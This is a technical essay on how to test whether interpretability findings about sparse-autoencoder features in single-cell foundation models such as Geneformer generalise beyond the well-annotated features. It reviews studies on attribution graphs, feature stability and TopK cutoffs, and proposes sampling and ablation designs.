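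The simplified diagrams leave out much more. Lindsey and colleagues set aside "boring" features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about numbers, even though the model needs them. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how much of the output such diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary parts. For the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues also added another pruning step and tagged nodes of interest to keep them from being pruned. The published graphs therefore depend partly on what the researchers found interesting. As a safeguard, they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions.

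*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that in 15 graphs annotated by people, the groups contained about 34 features per graph. Such graphs hold about 585 features at the pruning level used in the paper, so the groups cover roughly 6%. The paper's automated method, which uses a language model, grouped about 208. It still left most features ungrouped, partly because it was told to skip irrelevant ones.

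Labelling can also leave out features that pruning kept. Patel and colleagues tested their method on 100 questions about capitals that require the model to identify a state or country first. The method found a group for this intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the relevant feature was in the pruned graph, but the method hadn't put it in any group.

In a separate experiment, they annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, used a language model to pick the ten most interesting, and published two. These two graphs show what the method can find, but not how common such circuits are.

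### Importance rankings that change between training runs

Choosing features by effect works best if the top-ranked features reflect the model rather than an accident of SAE training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether they do by training several SAEs on each of ten language models, with different random starting values. They ranked features by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's predictions, and counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

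In GPT-2, the features that seemed most important were less reproducible than features picked at random. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for a random 50.

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, a few extremely large values that some models produce at certain tokens. These can put up to 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream along a single direction. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features but not their size, so it can reconstruct that direction in many equally good ways.

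An SAE could reconstruct (8, 0), for instance, using one feature with direction (1, 0) and an activity of 8, or two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activity of 5. The two features contribute (4, 3) and (4, −3), and the second numbers cancel. Zeroing one of them leaves a second number of 3 or −3 instead of 0. In four models, disturbing this kind of cancellation alone accounted for 88% to 100% of the average damage from ablating a top-50 feature. A feature can therefore rank highly because it balances other features, even if the model makes little use of what its label describes.

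Delisle and Tan used a fairly simple remedy: they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Geneformer's SAEs also use TopK, but they probably avoid the worst of this. In the language models, SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the variance they explained was at least that direction's share. If the same is true of Geneformer, where the SAEs explain 77% to 85% of the variance, no single direction can hold more than about 85%. The top features recurred less often than the rest in every language model where one direction held at least 93% of the variance, but more often than the rest in two Gemma models where it held 70% and 78%. The share would be easy to calculate directly for each Geneformer layer, and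 this is worth doing before ranking its features by their effect on the output.

### Inactive features and the activation cutoff

Attribution graphs normally contain only features that are active on the prompt, so they can miss a mechanism that works by keeping a feature off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The suppressed features don't appear in the graph for a known person, so researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

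The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it also omits how features change attention. On a multiple-choice question, for example, it shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option but not how the model identified that option. A feature that matters only because it redirects attention would get a low score, however large its real effect.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied what happens when an intervention changes which later features are active. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features, and the encoder gives three features scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An ablation lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1. The third feature now ranks in the top two, so its activity rises from 0 to 3.0, while the second feature's falls from 3.0 to 0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection,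 so it predicts a change of −0.1 for the second feature and none for the third.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs from neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li measured a graph's error relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. For one Pythia-70M pair, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739. A corrected version, which adds the predicted changes to every score and then applies TopK again, reduced this to 0.121.

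The standard graph's error depends heavily on the type of SAE. On another Pythia-70M model, the error was 0.794 with TopK SAEs and 0.075 at the same layers with SAEs that keep every positive score. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders give each feature its own threshold, so a feature can jump there too, but Li tested only the other two designs.

Better predictions of the features didn't lead to better predictions of the output. On a subject–verb agreement task, the corrected graph's output predictions had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The features that switch on or off imply a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the one that occurs in the model. A change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the predictions left out this change.

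Kendiukhov's tracing avoids the prediction problem by rerunning the model after each ablation. But Li's results support the earlier concern that some Geneformer edges mostly reflect competition inside the SAE, since a very small change in the stream can strongly affect a target close to the TopK cutoff. Recording each target's encoder score before TopK would show which edges depend on the cutoff.

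The cutoff also makes circuits differ between training runs. Li expressed the features of one SAE as combinations of features from another and used these to reconstruct the first SAE's graph. The reconstruction captured 85% of the graph, by squared edge weight, with all the second SAE's features, but only 47% with just the active ones. Adding the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff closed 73% of that gap. Two runs can therefore produce different-looking circuits mainly because different features just passed the cutoff.

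### From single prompts to many cells

An attribution graph describes one prompt, while an edge in Kendiukhov's circuits summarises 200 cells, or 20 in the exhaustive experiment. Sparse feature circuits are closer to Kendiukhov's in this respect, since Marks and colleagues averaged effects over many examples of a task.

Averaging can hide an effect that occurs in only some cells. Suppose ablating a source doesn't change a target in 180 of 200 cells, but in the other 20 it lowers the target by 1. The mean change is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so Cohen's d is −0.33 and the pair has no edge. A graph for one of those 20 cells could show a strong connection, but it couldn't show that the connection is absent in 90% of cells.

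Different prompts can also activate different features for the same purpose. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Comparing the twelve graphs feature by feature might make the mechanism seem to differ between prompts, even if it did the same thing each time.

Ameisen and colleagues also calculated connections that don't depend on the prompt. Many of the strongest were hard to interpret, and some large weights linked features that were never active together in their data. Weighting the connections by co-activation made them clearer. But this weighting can hide suppression, because a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time as the feature it suppresses.

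In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) applied attribution-based tracing to Cell2Sentence, a single-cell language model that represents a cell as a list of gene names. They gave it the top 128 genes of one endothelial cell (a cell from the lining of a blood vessel), and it identified the cell type correctly. They then picked final-layer features that were strongly active on the prompt's last token and traced backwards, keeping the largest contributors at each step.

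Hosokawa and colleagues used biological labels to choose which parts of this circuit to discuss, but not to choose where it started or which features it contained. Many of the features responded to other text in the prompt, so they focused on the features for gene names and highlighted VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, which all have well-known roles in endothelial cells. However, the prompt lists all three genes, so features for their names could be active even if the model didn't use them to identify the cell. The evidence would be stronger if the circuit favoured endothelial genes over the other genes in the prompt.

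Restricting the analysis to gene features also leaves out many other features. Hosokawa and colleagues found that only seven of 20 random features from layer 12 responded consistently to particular genes or gene families. The transcoders are also a rough substitute for the model's own MLPs. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, compared with 12.67 when the MLPs were removed. The published circuit covers a single cell, so it can't show which of its connections would recur often enough to count as edges in a study like Kendiukhov's.

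## What a test of generality would require

Choosing features by their effect avoids relying on labels but leaves most features unmeasured. Testing whether results from well-annotated features hold for the others requires ablating a representative sample of those others. Kendiukhov's layer-5 experiment came closest. Much of what it left out would take days or months to compute on a single laptop, although testing every combination of features is infeasible.

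### What the exhaustive experiment left out

The experiment skipped 511 live features because they were too rarely active. In the atlas, Kendiukhov counted a feature as live if it was active at least once in 100,000 held-out positions, or about 49 cells. If a feature is active in only one of those cells, a random sample of 20 cells would miss it about two times in three. Tracing it would require first finding cells where it is active, and the 2,000 cells behind the atlas should include about 40 such cells.

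The features of layer 5's SAE also fail to capture 15.4% of the variance. A researcher could treat this remainder as one extra source by subtracting it from the stream, running the later layers and counting the responses. This would take about three minutes for 200 cells. The remainder is much larger than one feature's contribution, so a fair test would compare it with a group of features that accounts for a similar share of the variance.

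The 4,065 traced features make up only 5% of Geneformer's live features outside the last layer. The experiment measured three of the 12 later layers, in one type of cell and one model. It ablated features one at a time, which can miss a feature that matters if another feature compensates for its loss.

### The cost of tracing more

The experiment made 81,300 ablation runs in 17.7 hours, or one every 0.78 seconds. The table applies that speed to larger experiments.

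| Experiment | Ablation runs | Time on one laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, 20 cells (the actual experiment) | 81,300 | 17.7 hours |
| Layer 5, 200 cells | 813,000 | 7.4 days |
| All 82,525 live features, 200 cells | 16.5 million | 150 days |
| All 8.3 million pairs in layer 5, 20 cells | 165 million | 4.1 years |
| All triplets in layer 5, 20 cells | 224 billion | 5,600 years |

These figures assume that every run takes as long as one from layer 5, that ablating two or three features takes no longer than ablating one, and that each experiment measures three later layers.

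The 150-day estimate includes layer 17, whose features have no later layer to affect, and assumes that every layer takes as long as layer 5. Runs that start deeper in the network are shorter. In the selective study, Kendiukhov's runs for 30 sources per layer took 150 minutes in layer 0, 140 in layer 5, 86 in layer 11 and 71 in layer 15. Interpolating between these times gives an average of about 80% of the layer-5 time. With layer 17 left out as well, the total falls to about 110 days.

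Measuring every later layer would take longer still. The selective study did this and took 1.35 seconds per run from layer 5, though its code may have been slower for other reasons too. At that speed, layer 5 would take 13 days and the whole model about 195 days. The runs don't depend on each other, so ten machines could finish the whole model in under three weeks, but they would need five months for the pairs in layer 5 alone.

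scGPT would be a much easier place to start. Kendiukhov's scGPT experiment made 18,495 passes in 37 minutes, or one every 0.12 seconds, while measuring all the later layers. At that rate, tracing all 22,479 live features outside the last layer in 200 cells would take about six days. This would produce a nearly complete map of one model's single-feature effects, and 69% of scGPT's features have no annotation, so it would also cover a large number of the features that selective tracing leaves out.

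### When a sample is enough

Some questions, such as which features are hubs, require a census, an experiment that traces every feature. Random sampling finds hubs only in proportion to the share of features traced, so finding 90% of the hubs requires tracing about 90% of the layer's features.

Tracing every feature, rather than a sample, matters even more for chains of edges. Suppose a researcher traces a random 10% of the features in each layer. Finding the chain from A to B to C requires ablating both A and B, which happens for only 1% of such chains. For a chain with three edges, the figure is 0.1%. A sampled graph would therefore look much more fragmented than the model's full graph, even if every measured edge were correct.

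A random sample of sources is enough to estimate averages such as the mean number of edges, the share that are negative, and how quickly effects fade with distance. It is also enough to estimate how many sources affect the average target, because every run measures all the targets. The estimate for one particular target would be poor. If 2.5% of sources affect it, a sample of 300 would contain only seven or eight of them.

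### How many features to trace

The sample should contain enough strongly annotated, weakly annotated and unannotated features to compare the three groups. A simple way to do this is to split the annotated features at the median annotation quality score, then draw equal numbers at random from each half and from the unannotated features. All 30 of the best-annotated features would also be worth tracing, since the original claims rest on them.

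To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ edges between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

features, where σ is the standard deviation of the edge counts. The log-normal approximation for layer 5 gives σ = 232. It also predicts that 17.9% of features have more than 500 edges, and Kendiukhov counted 18.7%, so it describes the data reasonably well.

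| Difference to detect | Features per group | Time for three groups, 200 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 100 edges (29% of the mean) | 85 | 11 hours |
| 50 edges (15%) | 340 | 1.9 days |
| 34 edges (10%) | 730 | 4.0 days |

The numbers apply to one comparison chosen in advance, such as strong versus unannotated. Testing all three pairs of groups and correcting for multiple comparisons raises 340 to about 450.

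With 340 features per group, the researcher could also estimate the mean for the whole layer to within about 15 edges, after weighting each group by its true size. The share of negative edges needs a similar calculation, but edges from the same source feature aren't independent, so the unit should be the source feature. If that share varies between sources with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 340 features per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points between groups.

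Sampling saves little time in layer 5, where a census takes only a week, but it saves far more across the whole model. Tracing 85 features per group in each of the 17 source layers would take about six days at the faster speed. If edge counts in other layers vary as much as in layer 5, this would be enough to detect a difference of 100 edges in any one layer and an average difference of about 24 edges across all 17. The results for each layer would still matter, because opposite differences in early and late layers could cancel in the average.

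### Matching on activity

To separate the effect of annotation from that of activation frequency, a researcher can sort the features into bins by frequency and draw the same number from each annotation group in every bin.

Suppose common features average 500 edges and rare ones 250, whether or not they are annotated. If 30% of annotated features and 60% of unannotated features are common, the annotated ones average 325 edges and the unannotated ones 400. A comparison matched on frequency would show that annotation makes no difference. But with 46% of features unannotated, tracing only annotated features would still understate the layer's mean by about 35 edges, since the bias formula gives 0.46 × (325 − 400). A study should therefore report both the matched and unmatched comparisons. Weighting the frequency bins by their true sizes recovers the unmatched one from the same data.

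### Screening every feature with gradients

A random sample of 1,020 features would contain only about 18 hubs. To find most of the other hubs without a census, a researcher could first estimate every feature's effect from gradients and then ablate those with the largest estimates. Gradients predicted the direction of single ablations' effects well in Guo and colleagues' language-model experiments, but nobody has tested them this way in Geneformer.

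A gradient describes changes in a single number, whereas an ablation can change thousands of later features. One solution is to give each target a random sign, +1 or −1, and add up the signed responses. If ablating a source changes target j by gⱼ, and sⱼ is that target's sign, then

E[(Σ sⱼgⱼ)²] = Σ gⱼ²

because the cross terms cancel on average. For two targets with responses of 3 and −1, the four possible choices of signs give sums of 2, 4, −4 and −2. The squares of these average 10, which is 3² + (−1)².

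The researcher draws new random signs for each cell, runs one backward pass, and multiplies the gradient by the change that each ablation would make. With 200 cells, the random signs add an error of roughly 10% to the estimate for a feature that is active in all of them and affects many targets. One set of passes gives estimates for every feature in all the layers before the target layer, probably in well under an hour. Since TopK switches features on and off abruptly, the responses should be the encoder scores before TopK.

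This method estimates the total size of a feature's effects rather than its number of edges, so it would give a low rank to a feature with thousands of tiny but consistent effects. That may be an advantage for anyone interested in which features matter most.

The random sample makes it possible to estimate how many hubs the screening misses, which ablating only the top-ranked features would not. For example, if the gradients placed 16 of the sample's 18 hubs in the top tenth of the layer, the screening would find an estimated 89% of all hubs, with a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 99%.

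The averages should come from the random sample alone. Suppose its 1,020 features have a mean of 343 edges, and the researcher adds 400 top-ranked features with a mean of 900. The combined mean would be 500, which describes neither group nor the layer. Tracing all 1,420 features in 200 cells would take about two and a half days.

### Measures and baselines

The main measures should apply to every feature, labelled or not, as edge counts and signs already do. Researchers could add the average size of the responses, not divided by their standard deviation, and the change in Geneformer's accuracy at predicting missing genes.

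A researcher can measure coherence without database labels by counting how many of their top 20 genes two features joined by an edge share. Two random lists of 20 from 10,000 genes share 0.04 genes on average, but some genes appear on many features' lists, so the baseline should be pairs of features from the same layers that have no edge between them. This measure would cover all the edges that the 52.9% figure omits. It could miss a true relationship between features that respond to different genes in the same pathway, so researchers would still need the labels.

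To test label-based coherence, the researcher could shuffle whole sets of labels among features with similar numbers of terms, recalculating coherence after each of 1,000 shuffles. If the average coherence with shuffled labels were 45%, only about 8 of the 52.9 percentage points would remain to be explained. If it were 10%, Kendiukhov's interpretation would be much stronger.

Edge counts need a baseline, and the one used in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) would be suitable. The paper applied the same random rotation to every direction in an SAE's dictionary, which keeps the angles between features but destroys their relationship to the model. In Geneformer, subtracting a rotated direction would disturb the stream by the same amount at the same genes as subtracting the original, without removing what the feature represents.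 If the rotated features averaged 300 edges, most of the 343 would be a response to disturbance in general. The share of negative edges needs a different baseline, which removes whatever the stream already contains along a random direction.

### Separate cells for choosing and measuring

Features that rank highest in one set of cells usually do so partly by luck. Suppose all 4,065 features truly had 343 edges, and measurement error had a standard deviation of 50 edges. The 20 features with the highest counts would average about 487 edges in the first set of cells, but about 343 in a new set.

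Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on a separate 1,755. A Geneformer study could do the same with cells. It could also count an edge only if the edge passes the thresholds in both sets of cells, which would remove many of the false edges that a 20-cell experiment produces. The researcher should fix the annotation groups and the main comparison before looking at the ablation results.

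### Whether another SAE would find the same features

All of this would describe the features of only one SAE per layer, and a second SAE with different random starting values might learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs, the kind Kendiukhov trained, depended more on the starting values than an older design did.

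In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. With 32 features active at a time, as in Geneformer's SAEs, 62% of features were stable and 5% were unstable. Lim and colleagues compared three SAEs for Pythia-70M and found that the result depended heavily on how many features were active at once.

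The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. The small-sample SAEs soon reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well, but took much longer to learn the same features.

| Study | Model and SAE | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|
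| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 30% in both of two SAEs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 32 active | 62% in at least 95% of the other SAEs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 active | 52% in at least 95% of the other SAEs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 64 active | 64% in all three SAEs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 256 active | 3% in all three SAEs |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens | 2% shared with the 500-million-token SAE |
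| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 50 million tokens | 29% shared with the 500-million-token SAE |

Kendiukhov trained each Geneformer SAE on a subsample of only 1 million gene positions. The language-model results don't carry over directly, because one cell line probably produces less varied activity than general text, and Geneformer's dictionaries are small, which tends to increase overlap. Training two more SAEs for layer 5 would settle the question, which good reconstruction cannot do.

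The number of features that two SAEs share depends on how a match is defined. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) distinguishes features that have only a similar decoder direction in the other SAE from shared features, which must match in both the encoder and the decoder. In Ghosh and colleagues' 5-million-token SAE, 67% of features had the same counterpart whether matched by encoder or by decoder, but only 2% were similar enough to count as shared. The stricter definition suits ablation because the encoder determines where a feature is active and the decoder determines what the ablation removes.

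### Stability and annotation

Stability could also be a source of selection bias. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features had better verbal explanations than unstable ones and a much larger effect on the model's predictions. Unstable features were active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many, but still found only a modest effect. If annotated Geneformer features are also more stable, choosing them would tend to overstate how much the average feature affects the output.

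Stability also matters for interpreting the eight unannotated features among layer 5's 20 most connected. If a second SAE contains the same eight, they are good candidates for unfamiliar biology or abstractions. If it doesn't, their edges may partly reflect how the first SAE happened to divide the stream.

Lim and colleagues found a way to estimate from a single SAE whether a feature will recur. Their best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Contrary to their expectation, features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. A predictor combining crowding with five other statistics ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. But a predictor fitted on Pythia did worse than chance on GPT-2 until they rescaled the statistics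 for the new model. Someone would need to check that it works in Geneformer before using it to dismiss a hub.

An unstable feature may still represent something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different SAEs occupy much the same region of the model's activity, even though their individual directions differ. Ablating a group of these features together might therefore have a reproducible effect even when ablating each one alone doesn't.

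A general result can hold even if the same features don't recur. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve equations from physics. SAEs with different starting values learned quite different features, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were was stable across networks trained from different starting values. For Geneformer, the useful test would be to repeat the comparison of strong, weak and unannotated groups with each of three SAEs. With 340 features per group, this would take less than six days for layer 5. Repeating it in tissue cells and in scGPT would show whether any difference between the groups is specific to Geneformer in K562 cells.

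### An unselected survey of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, slides based on a 2004 chapter with Field, Olshausen argued that researchers had based their account of the primary visual cortex (V1) on an unrepresentative sample of neurons. Electrodes more easily pick up neurons with large electrical signals, and experimenters favoured neurons that fired often and responded clearly to visual stimuli. Olshausen estimated that they had missed 50–60% of neurons because of low firing rates alone, and considered 40% a generous estimate of the share that had been adequately sampled.

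A threshold on activity can distort an average considerably. If neurons' firing rates are exponentially distributed with a mean of 4 spikes per second, and researchers record only the neurons that fire above that rate, they keep 37% of them and measure a mean of 8. The threshold in the layer-5 experiment is far more lenient, but a stricter one could have a similar effect.

The Allen Institute later surveyed the mouse visual cortex with standardised equipment and procedures. In earlier work, according to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, researchers often tuned the stimuli by hand to suit each neuron. The imaging dataset now covers more than 63,000 neurons in six areas. Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought* quotes Saskia de Vries, who led the 2020 study with Jérôme Lecoq and Michael Buice. She didn't regard the earlier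 studies as mistaken, but said that "those cells turn out to be a very small fraction of all neurons".

The comparison doesn't cleanly measure selection bias, because much of the classical work used cats and monkeys and the recording methods differed. The survey was also limited to neurons that the mice's genetic modifications had made visible. But it measured neurons that earlier experimenters tended to pass over, which made it possible to find out how common the textbook kind was. In Geneformer, a researcher can test both kinds of feature in the same experiment and the same cells, which avoids most of these confounding differences.
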